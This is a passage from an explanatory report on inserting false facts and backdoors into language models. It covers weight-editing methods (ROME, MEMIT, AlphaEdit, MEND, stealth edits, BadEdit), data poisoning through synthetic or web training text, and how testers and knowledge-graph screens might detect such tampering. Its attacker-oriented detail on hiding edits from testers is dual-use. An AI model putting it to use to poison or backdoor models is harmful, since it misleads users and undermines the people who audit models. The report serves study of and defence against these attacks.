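Inverting $C$ means inverting its diagonal entries, so $C^{-1}k = (\tfrac14, 1) = (0.25, 1)$. The denominator is $(C^{-1}k)^\top k = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25$, and dividing the row by it gives $(0.2, 0.8)$. The update is the gap times this row:

$$W^* - W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ -0.2 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

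Adding it to $W$ gives the edited matrix, which returns the new value for $k$ exactly:

$$W^* k = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.8 \\ -0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1,0)$, which is common in ordinary text, used to return $(1,0)$ and now returns $(1.2, -0.2)$, a change of 0.2 in each coordinate. The rare key $(0,1)$ used to return $(0,1)$ and now returns $(0.8, 0.2)$, a change of 0.8 in each coordinate. Both keys overlap equally with $k$, but the edit changes the rare key's output four times as much.

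Other matrices would store the same new pair. The table compares four of them by how far they move each coordinate of the output for the two keys. The last column gives the total squared movement over the five sample tokens.

| Change to $W$ | Common key $(1,0)$ | Rare key $(0,1)$ | Total over five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First column only | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Both columns equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
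| Second column only | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ROME | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

When $C$ is the identity matrix, the formula spreads the change equally, regardless of how often each key occurs. Even leaving the common key unchanged does worse than ROME, because squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones.

$C$ protects other inputs only on average over the text used to compute it. If that text is Wikipedia, an input that is rare there, such as the name of an unusual drug, contributes little to $C$, and the edit could change the layer's output for it considerably. Testers therefore have reason to include uncommon subjects close to the one they suspect was edited.

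Han and colleagues print $C = kk^\top$ and call it the covariance matrix of the key $k$. If $k$ were a single key, the formula would not work. In the example $kk^\top$ would be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has identical rows, so it has no inverse. The product of one key with itself never has an inverse when keys have more than one entry. The formula needs $C = KK^\top$, where $K$ is a matrix with many keys as its columns, as in Meng and colleagues' derivation, which Han and colleagues cite. Gupta and colleagues point out that $C$ has an inverse if $K$ contains at least as many independent keys as a key has entries. GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 entries, so 6,400 independent keys are enough, far fewer than the 100,000 keys that Meng and colleagues sampled.

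In Han and colleagues' optimisation problem, too, the only goal is to bring $Wk$ as close as possible to the false value. All four changes in the table achieve this perfectly. Han and colleagues' update follows only if the attacker also wants to preserve the layer's other outputs.

### Whether the edited layer has to hold the fact

Causal tracing suggested that ROME works by overwriting a fact where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues supported this explanation by applying ROME at different layers and token positions in GPT-2 XL. The edits carried over best to new wordings when they targeted the last token of the subject in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, which is in the same region that tracing had identified. However, both results were averages over many facts.

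Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completed correctly, then used ROME to replace each one, trying nine layers from the first to the last. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at layers with a large tracing effect for that fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their largest tracing effect outside the layers that editors normally change, for instance in layers 16 to 20, but ROME still replaced them by editing layer 6.

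Hase and colleagues also found that knowing which layer was edited accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. They concluded that edit success depends heavily on the choice of layer and hardly at all on the tracing effect.

The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so the layer number probably predicts success so well mainly because edits to the last layer do worse. Neither the layer nor tracing helps much on reworded prompts, where the layer accounted for only 27.9% of the variation and tracing added 2.4 points. Tracing remained uninformative when they looked only at the 74 facts with effects concentrated in a few layers, and when they used ROME to erase a fact instead of replacing it.

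Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. A large enough push towards "Rome" from one layer could outweigh several smaller ones towards "Paris". They did not test this hypothesis.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) compared the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" and looked for a single direction within the key vector that carried the difference. Copying only the Colosseum prompt's component along that direction into the Eiffel Tower prompt could change "Paris" to "Rome". But copying the whole key vector had a negligible effect, so the layer was not what normally made the two answers differ.

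The direction worked because it combined two unrelated parts. One part differs between the two monuments, but $W$ maps it to zero, so it normally has no effect on the answer. The other can push the answer towards Rome but normally has about the same strength for both monuments. Moving along the combined direction uses the difference in the first part to activate the second. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway. They found that in many middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has approximately the same effect as a closely related change along one direction.

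On this account, an edit needs only two things from a layer: its keys must differ between subjects, so that the row of the edit can pick out the Eiffel Tower, and later blocks must respond to the shift in its output. Many layers meet both conditions without ever having stored "Paris", so a successful edit does not prove that the fact was there. A search limited to the layers that causal tracing highlights could also miss a planted fact.

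Newer experiments confirm that tracing does not reliably locate a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. If the fact were stored in one place, tracing should lead to the same layer whatever the wording.

Tracing is still somewhat useful on average over many facts. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a corrected version of ROME to edit GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B at different layers. In each model, one fixed layer worked nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. Layers chosen with causal tracing usually did somewhat worse than those chosen with the researchers' own gradient-based method, but better than random ones. The gap was sometimes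 large. On facts from Wikipedia biographies, editing Gemma3-12B at the best fixed layer gave 85% accuracy on the edited prompt, compared with 68% at the layer chosen with tracing.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) suggests that the usefulness of tracing depends on the model. It studies models that fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream also worked in layers where tracing found little effect. Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) did so for six models and found that the peak tracing effect can move when a developer trains a base model to follow instructions, as it did in Qwen3, from layer 8 to layer 14.

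The claim that the subject's last token is important has held up better than any claim about layers. Hase and colleagues accept it, and *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found the strongest tracing effects at that token in GPT-J, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. That paper tested rules, such as formulas, rather than the locations and professions used in earlier tests.

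The special role of MLP layers is less certain. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing experiments on 17 models. Early MLP layers again had large effects in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention layers had the larger effect in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The evidence for attention's role is mixed. Cutting off those attention layers as Meng and colleagues had done barely reduced the effect, and Choe and colleagues saw attention's contribution clearly only when they blocked its output altogether. If they are right, a ROME edit to a Qwen model changes a part of the network that contributes less to recalling the fact, though by Makelov and colleagues' argument the edit could still work.

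## Other editing methods, and the damage edits can do

ROME stores one new fact in one matrix, which may be enough for an attacker with a single false claim. To make the model place several hundred landmarks in the wrong cities, the attacker would have to run ROME several hundred times, and each run can disturb the facts stored by earlier ones. Other methods edit many facts at once, use a trained network to predict the weight change, or leave the original weights unchanged and add a separate memory.

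### Many facts in one calculation

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. It puts the keys of all the new facts side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_1$. The columns of a second matrix, $R$, are the gaps between the outputs the editor wants and the layer's current outputs. The change to the layer is

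$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is ROME's matrix $C$ times a constant. As Gupta and colleagues explain, ROME's equations require the layer to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT's only make the error small and balance it against the disturbance to old outputs.

The earlier worked example had the key $k = (1,1)$, a gap of $(1,-1)$ and a matrix $C$ with 4 and 1 on its diagonal. With the constant set to 1, MEMIT's change is

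$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac19 & \tfrac49 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is five-ninths of ROME's. The layer now returns about $(1.56, 0.44)$ for $k$ instead of the intended $(2, 0)$, but its outputs for other keys also move only five-ninths as far. In ROME the constant cancels out. Here a larger constant protects the old outputs better and weakens the edit.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first searches for a vector that would produce the new answer if it appeared at the last of these layers. The edit to layer 3 is then meant to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector at layer 8 and this target, the edit to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on. Because MEMIT remeasures the gap before each edit, later edits can make up for part of what earlier ones missed.

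Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 false statements into GPT-J and checked how often the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. It did so in 98.9% of cases with MEMIT and 50.2% with ROME, which was run once per fact. The ROME result is about chance, which is what a model too damaged to distinguish the two answers would score. For small numbers of facts, ROME's edits held up better than MEMIT's when prompts were reworded, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's exact fit.

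Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* that the change MEMIT makes to a matrix normally has a rank equal to the number of facts inserted. Someone with the original weights could therefore count them.

### Changing only what ordinary text does not use

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the conflict between new facts and old ones. They collect 100,000 keys for knowledge they want to preserve in a matrix $K_0$ and compute a projection $P$ that keeps only the directions these keys do not use. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ then leaves the preserved outputs alone:

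$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = W K_0$$

If ordinary text produced only the key $(1,0)$, an edit could change just the second column of $W$. A landmark with the key $(1,1)$ would then get its new value, and the output for $(1,0)$ would stay the same.

When facts arrive in several rounds, the two methods differ only slightly. With $K_p$ for the keys of earlier rounds, the changes are

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = R K_1^\top \big(K_p K_p^\top + K_1 K_1^\top + K_0 K_0^\top\big)^{-1}$$

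$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^\top P \big(K_p K_p^\top P + K_1 K_1^\top P + I\big)^{-1}$$

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, 65.7% with MEMIT and 64.4% with ROME. On GPT-J, MEMIT did almost as well as AlphaEdit.

Fang and colleagues prove that preserved outputs stay the same, but the proof requires directions in which the preserved keys have no component. In practice there may be none, because ROME relies on $C$ being invertible, which means that the keys have some component in every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if the keys have only a very small component in it. Each edit can still disturb old knowledge slightly, and over thousands of edits these disturbances may add up.

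### Trained editors and added memories

MEND and MALMEN leave the calculation to a second neural network. For each new fact, MEND computes the gradient, which shows how ordinary fine-tuning would adjust the weights, and the second network $g_\phi$ turns it into an edit:

$$\Delta = -\,g_\phi(\nabla_W L)$$

Here $L$ is a penalty that shrinks as the new answer becomes more likely. Developers train $g_\phi$ beforehand on many sample edits, so that its edits produce the new answers and leave unrelated answers unchanged. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so $g_\phi$ only has to transform those two vectors rather than millions of separate numbers. MALMEN, a later method for editing many facts, combines the predicted changes by least squares, much as MEMIT does.

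Youssef and colleagues report that a trained MEND network changes ten facts in LLaMA-7B in under 7 seconds, compared with almost 170 for MEMIT. But an attacker has to train the network first, and MEND works poorly when there are many facts to change. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, its performance dropped sharply at six facts.

GRACE and WISE keep the original weights and add a memory. GRACE stores pairs of a reference vector $c_j$ and a replacement output $v_j$. If the vector $h$ that reaches the chosen layer is close enough to a reference vector, the layer returns the replacement:

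$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} v_j & \text{if } \|h - c_j\| \le \varepsilon_j \\ \text{the usual output} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

WISE keeps an altered copy of part of one layer and uses it for questions that seem related to an edit. Methods such as WISE and GRACE suit a company that controls its own software better than an attacker who publishes weights. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stealth edits to large language models* that GRACE requires rewriting the model's code. A user who loads the weights into standard software would not get GRACE's added memory.

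They also work less well than early reports suggested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that Llama 2 7B had got wrong, edited the correct answers into the model one edit at a time, and then let it answer freely. It answered correctly 22% of the time with WISE and 1% with GRACE, compared with 59% with ROME.

The table compares the families. The percentages come from Youssef and colleagues.

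| Method | How it produces the change | Share of original weights changed | Number of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | A formula for one key | At most 1% | One or a few |
| MEMIT | A formula for all keys together, over several layers | At most 3.4% | Thousands, if inserted together |
| AlphaEdit | MEMIT's formula with a projection | Same layers as MEMIT | A few thousand, in batches |
| MEND | A trained network | About 4% or less | One or a few |
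| MALMEN | A trained network and least squares | At most 7% | Many |
| GRACE, WISE | An added memory | None | Many stored, but few reach the answers |

### Edits tied to one prompt or trigger

A ROME edit responds to a subject's name in almost any sentence, while the stealth edits that Sutton and colleagues describe respond to one complete prompt. In principle, a stealth edit turns one entry of the layer's key into a detector that is active when the layer receives the vector at the end of that prompt and close to zero otherwise. When active, the detector adds an output that leads to the chosen answer. ROME and MEMIT edits have no threshold to keep them inactive on other prompts, so they shift the layer's output at least slightly for nearly every input.

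Sutton and colleagues proved that how selective a detector can be depends on the intrinsic dimension of the model's internal vectors, which is roughly the number of independent directions over which they spread out. The higher this dimension is, the less likely another prompt is to set off the detector by accident. In many cases, the calculation can run on a laptop.

Like a backdoor, such an edit is poorly suited to misleading the public. It is more dangerous where software sends a model the same prompt every time. A tester who doesn't know the prompt is very unlikely to find the edit.

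According to Youssef and colleagues, BadEdit can install a backdoor by editing a model's weights, using as few as 15 examples and taking about two minutes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, warns that large language models accept so many inputs that traditional ways of detecting backdoors become computationally infeasible.

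### When edits break the model

These attacks would hardly matter if editing ruined models, since people would stop using a chatbot that produced gibberish. There is some evidence that editing can do this. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes "disabling edits", single ROME edits that cripple a model, and reports that MEMIT is more robust to them.

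Much of this problem came from an error in ROME's original code. Yang and colleagues note that the code treated keys inconsistently, and they use a corrected version called R-ROME. The formula divides by $(C^{-1}k)^\top k$, which is always positive if $k$ is the same key in both places. The original code mixed a key averaged over several preceding texts with one taken from the bare prompt, so the denominator could come close to zero and make the change very large. In the worked example, the denominator is 1.25. If the second $k$ were $(1, -0.2)$ instead of $(1,1)$, the denominator would be 0.05 and the row of the edit would be 25 times as large.

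R-ROME, the corrected code, uses the same key throughout. Yang and colleagues used it and five other methods to make single edits to Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 models, and found only minor side effects on unrelated questions. The objection therefore fails for an attacker who uses R-ROME to insert one claim.

Long series of edits are a different problem. After $n$ ROME edits, the layer's output for an unrelated key $q$ is

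$$W_n q = Wq + \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, s_i(q)$$

where $r_i$ is the gap that edit $i$ closed and $s_i(q)$ is the share of it that reaches $q$. Each term may be small, but nothing in ROME's formula keeps the sum small. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli changed facts in GPT-J one at a time and found that it gradually lost earlier edits and other facts, then failed abruptly. With MEMIT the model forgot almost three times fewer earlier edits than with ROME, though its answers about related subjects still declined steadily.

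R-ROME does not prevent this. After Yang and colleagues used it to make 1,000 corrections one at a time, none of their three models got more than 0.1% of the corrected questions right. The models also got nearly all unrelated questions wrong.

A company that corrects facts as news comes in has to make edits in sequence, but an attacker can choose all the false claims beforehand and insert them together. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT worked best on Llama 3 when they made all the edits in a single batch. When they split only 100 facts into five rounds of 20, the success rate for the first 20 edits dropped sharply as they made later rounds of edits.

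Yang and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of answers were right even with a single batch of 1,000 facts, far below the 98.9% that Meng and colleagues reported for GPT-J. The two studies used different models and facts, and they also scored answers differently. Meng and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers, while Yang and colleagues let the model write until it stopped and judged the whole reply. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. For single ROME edits to Llama 3, letting replies run on instead of cutting them off at the expected length reduced success from 95% to 48%. An edit can therefore visibly damage the answer it was meant to change even if it leaves the rest of the model intact.

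### Newer model designs

Many current open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces the single MLP layer in a block with many smaller ones called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token, for example 8 out of 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The combined output is

$$v = \sum_{j} g_j W_j k_j$$

where $g_j$ is the weight the router gives to expert $j$, and $W_j$ and $k_j$ are that expert's own matrix and key. An edit has to divide its change among several experts. It also alters the input to later routers, which may then pick different experts and disturb answers that have nothing to do with the edit.

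*MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B. After 1,000 edits by plain fine-tuning, the sets of experts that the routers picked before and after editing overlapped by only about 24% to 31%. The paper's own method restricts each expert's change to directions that barely affect the knowledge to be preserved, as AlphaEdit does, and computes the changes one expert at a time. With this method, the overlap was 87% to 90%, and the model preferred the new answer for 99% of the 1,000 false facts. GPT-OSS-20B preferred the new answer 96% of the time, but only 44% of the time when the prompts were reworded.

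A mixture-of-experts design makes a model harder to edit but doesn't protect it from editing. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to edit these models. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts, it computed the weight changes for 1,000 facts in under two minutes, compared with about twelve for MoEEdit. Neither time includes the search for the new values. The faster method succeeded for 89% of the facts and MoEEdit for 93%.

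Other design choices may matter more. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, tested AlphaEdit on models that Fang and colleagues had not tried. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5-3B preferred the new answer in 99.8% of cases, but Gemma-2 2B in only 45%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalisation step after Gemma's MLP layer, which rescales the layer's output, including the edit's effect. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that result is hard to interpret because the model ranked true and false answers about equally before any edit.

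### How many false facts before the damage shows

ROME, which edits one fact at a time, can make only a small number of edits before the model degrades. In Meng and colleagues' tests, GPT-J still did well after 10 edits but had begun to degrade by 32. They used ROME before its code was corrected, so R-ROME, the corrected version, might last somewhat longer, though Yang and colleagues found that it fails well before 1,000 edits.

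Inserting facts together greatly raises the limit. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, the variety of the model's wording, a rough measure of fluency, had hardly changed. But on questions about similar subjects, the model preferred the true answer in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5%. A tester could notice this damage by asking about landmarks similar to an altered one, though a person chatting with the model might miss it.

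AlphaEdit seems to keep working up to about 3,000 facts edited in batches. Suresh and Hariharan tested it with up to 10,000 edits on four models. At 5,000 edits, all four preferred the new answer only 48% to 49% of the time, which is about chance. By 10,000, GPT-J had returned to 98% and Llama 3 8B to 69%. Lasting damage would not easily explain this recovery, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real. General tests give clearer evidence of damage to Llama 3 8B. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on a reading test dropped sharply after about 5,000.

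The probabilities still look right after 3,000 facts, but the text itself may deteriorate much earlier. Suresh and Hariharan matched AlphaEdit's published probabilities after 2,000 edits, yet the edited models wrote incoherent text. They could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code was to blame, so it is still unclear how many facts can be edited before people would find the model unusable.

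General damage to a model is a useful warning sign for testers only when an attacker has inserted many claims or edited carelessly. Inserting hundreds of claims one by one would probably damage the model so badly that a tester would notice after asking a few ordinary questions.

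## Teaching a false fact through training text

An attacker who cannot edit a model's weights directly may still be able to change them through its training text. A model can learn to repeat a false sentence from text with very little variety, but learning to use the claim requires a different kind of text.

### Why repetition teaches parroting

Training lowers a penalty that measures how badly the model predicts each token $x_t$ from the tokens before it:

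$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the training text repeats "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" a thousand times. The only surprising token is "Rome". Once the model gives "Rome" a high probability after those words, the sentence adds almost nothing to $L$, so further copies teach it almost nothing. The model can reach that point without changing its predictions about which river is nearest to the tower or which trains go there.

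Varied documents contain more details that the model would not predict. A timetable might list a bus that crosses the Tiber on its way to the tower, and a guidebook might recommend a Roman café next door. Changing what the model associates with the tower improves its predictions for all of these texts.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested the effect of varying the training documents. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different writing prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description of the false claim. Variety made little difference to how the model answered direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in related reasoning. Slocum and colleagues' explanation is that diverse documents force the model to connect the claim to its existing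 knowledge.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured the gap between a model's ability to repeat a claim and its ability to use it. They trained eight models on 1,000 formulaic statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matching models on the true capitals. They then tested the models with a guessing game, in which software started with eight cities and asked a model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The software then picked the city that best fit the answers. The table gives the results for four of the models.

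| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | False capital picked in the game, after true statements | False capital picked in the game, after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

The rules of the game make the false capital, Berlin, hard to pick. Paris and Berlin fall on opposite sides in four of the seven questions, and Berlin usually needs three of those four answers. But the smallest model's answers in the game differ from its direct answers even before the software picks a capital. When asked directly, the model preferred the false capital every time. On a single question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on true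 statements.

Training on false statements also caused mistakes with no visible link to the planted claim. Gemma-2-9B-it picked the right capital in 88.1% of games after training on true statements and 61.7% after training on false ones. This drop was far larger than the rise in games where it picked the planted false capital. If a model's answers fit Paris on two of the four questions that separate the cities and Berlin on the other two, one more wrong answer can make a third city fit best. A tester who looks only for "Berlin" would miss such errors.

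Tian and Rizoiu did not train any model on varied documents about the capitals, so the game shows parroting but not what would fix it. The evidence that variety matters comes from Slocum and colleagues' comparison.

### Synthetic document finetuning

Safety researchers developed synthetic document finetuning (SDF) because controlling what a model believes could help keep it safe. One proposed use is to replace dangerous technical knowledge with false information. Slocum and colleagues mostly used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. One of their harmless test claims was that professionals bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

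1. They wrote what they call a universe context, several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. It gives background, supporting reasons and consequences. It also settles questions that the bare claim leaves open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, would a year still be as long?
2. A language model listed types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents, and criticised and revised them.
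3. The researchers added an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. They trained the model to predict the next token of this mixture, as in pre-training. The mixture contained 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.

The training text includes web pages because a model trained on the synthetic documents alone sometimes brought up the claim in answer to distantly related questions. In some cases it could even identify the false claim it had recently learned. Adding web text made both less common.

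The synthetic documents were about 500 tokens long, so 40,000 of them come to some 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and their answers typically began to favor the false claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000. Repeating a smaller set more often could also teach plausible claims, but it worked less well for blatant falsehoods. For one blatant falsehood, 80% of open-ended answers agreed with the claim after training on 40,000 documents, compared with 50% after training on 2,000 documents repeated many times.

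SDF tended to work better on false claims that were more plausible to the model before training. The researchers measured plausibility by giving the original model multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it assigned to the false option. Across 24 claims, this probability accounted for close to 60% of the variation in most measures of how well SDF worked. A wrong detail about an obscure drug should therefore be easier to teach than a new location for the Eiffel Tower.

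Slocum and colleagues found little sign that models discount text from unreliable sources. They rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody in particular, and the results were about the same. It mattered more that the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly. Developers who worry about false text have to remove it before training, because the model seems unlikely to filter it out during training.

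Claims taught through SDF often survived direct challenges, while AlphaEdit did poorly when the researchers gave it the same stories split into single sentences. But SDF is a poor guide to what an outsider can do, because whoever runs it controls the whole training set, half of which supports the claim, and decides when training stops.

### Medical falsehoods in pre-training data

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closer to the outsider's position in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a study in Nature Medicine. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, and trained their own models from scratch on the result. These models had 1.3 billion and 4 billion weights. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, wrongly told physicians that the team had injected misinformation into "GPT-4 and LlaMA 2",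 which are much larger.

For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, researchers first sorted the parts of The Pile by how easily a member of the public could have added falsehoods to them. They counted PubMed, a database of medical research, as stable and the Common Crawl, a copy of much of the open web, as vulnerable. PubMed supplied most of the mentions of medical terms, but the web supplied a significant share. The researchers then used a commercial language model to write false medical articles averaging 600 tokens. Generating 50,000 of them cost less than $100, according to the paper's supplement.

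During training, false articles randomly replaced some of the normal text. They made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text for six of the smaller models. Of the much lower shares also tested, the smallest that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001%, in the 4-billion-weight model. That model trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles. This is close to the smallest number of documents that worked in SDF, although here the model trained on about 100,000 times as much accurate text as false text.

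Alber and colleagues gave their models openings such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks", and reviewers judged whether the continuation could harm a patient. The false articles on a topic did not all make the same claim. One might play down the side effects of an operation, while another might recommend it for the wrong condition. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of false text can make a model less safe on a topic, but not that an attacker can choose the exact sentence a patient will read, such as one giving a dose of 8,000 mg. A statistically significant increase in harmful continuations is one that chance is unlikely to explain, and it can still be small.

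The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on common tests, among them MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams. These tests are a weak check on models of this size, which do badly on medical exams to begin with and so have little accuracy to lose. But larger models give a similar result. Tian and Rizoiu taught false capitals to Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.39 points. The same training on true capitals lowered the score by 0.31 points less, a difference that could be due to chance. A drop in such a score can show that a model was trained further, but not that the training text was false.

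Alber and colleagues also tried to correct the poisoned models. They prompted the model to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied it with relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a model poisoned at 0.1% on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these methods significantly reduced harmful answers. Their models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two methods might work better on an ordinary chatbot.

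### Screening answers with a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues propose a defence that checks the poisoned model's output without changing the model. It relies on a knowledge graph, a collection of fact triples such as (aspirin, may treat, headache). Their graph contained 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 triples, and came from BIOS, a graph that other researchers had extracted automatically from PubMed.

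The check has three steps. GPT-4 first turns the model's answer into triples. A second, smaller model then matches each term to the nearest one in the graph, such as "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". Finally, software looks for the whole triple in the graph and flags the answer as potentially harmful if the triple is missing. Negative statements need separate treatment because a missing triple supports them. For example, the graph does not link aspirin to the treatment of hemorrhagic stroke, so "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" counts as correct.

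The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures make it look more usable than it is. The supplement also gives a precision of 80.3%, the share of flagged passages that were really harmful, and an accuracy of 78.1%. If $p$ is the share of harmful passages in the test, the screen missed $0.081p$ of all passages and wrongly flagged

$$0.919p \left(\frac{1}{0.803} - 1\right) \approx 0.225p$$

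Together these errors must equal the 21.9% of passages that the screen got wrong, so $p$ is about 0.71. This means about 29% of the passages were harmless. The screen wrongly flagged about 16% of all passages, which is more than half of the harmless ones. In a hospital, where nearly all answers should be harmless, most warnings would be false alarms.

A graph can also only check the kinds of relation it contains. The relations Alber and colleagues list include "may treat", "may cause" and "contraindication". A graph limited to such relations could catch a drug recommended for the wrong disease but could not distinguish a maximum dose of 4,000 mg from one of 8,000 mg.

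Checking the training text itself would be better in principle, but *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review for health systems, describes a full check by medical experts as impractical and far too expensive given the size of current training sets.

### What 250 documents can teach

Early research on pre-training attacks used much larger doses of poisoned data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights and poisoned 0.1% of the training data. They tested four attacks, which aimed to make a model produce useless output, change its beliefs, comply with harmful requests, or reveal its prompt. Three of the four effects were still measurable after the models had been trained as chatbots. The useless output persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

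*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. Large models had seemed protected because developers train them on more text, so poisoning a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%, would soon require more text than an attacker could plausibly write. Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

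Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The models learned to write gibberish after the trigger but otherwise wrote normally. This is a backdoor, and the main experiment involved no factual claims. In further tests, the trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

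A rough calculation shows why the number may not carry over to facts. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models settle conflicts in their training text partly by how often each claim appears. In the simplest case, the probability of the false answer would be its share of the relevant statements:

$$P(\text{false answer}) \approx \frac{n_{\text{false}}}{n_{\text{false}} + n_{\text{true}}}$$

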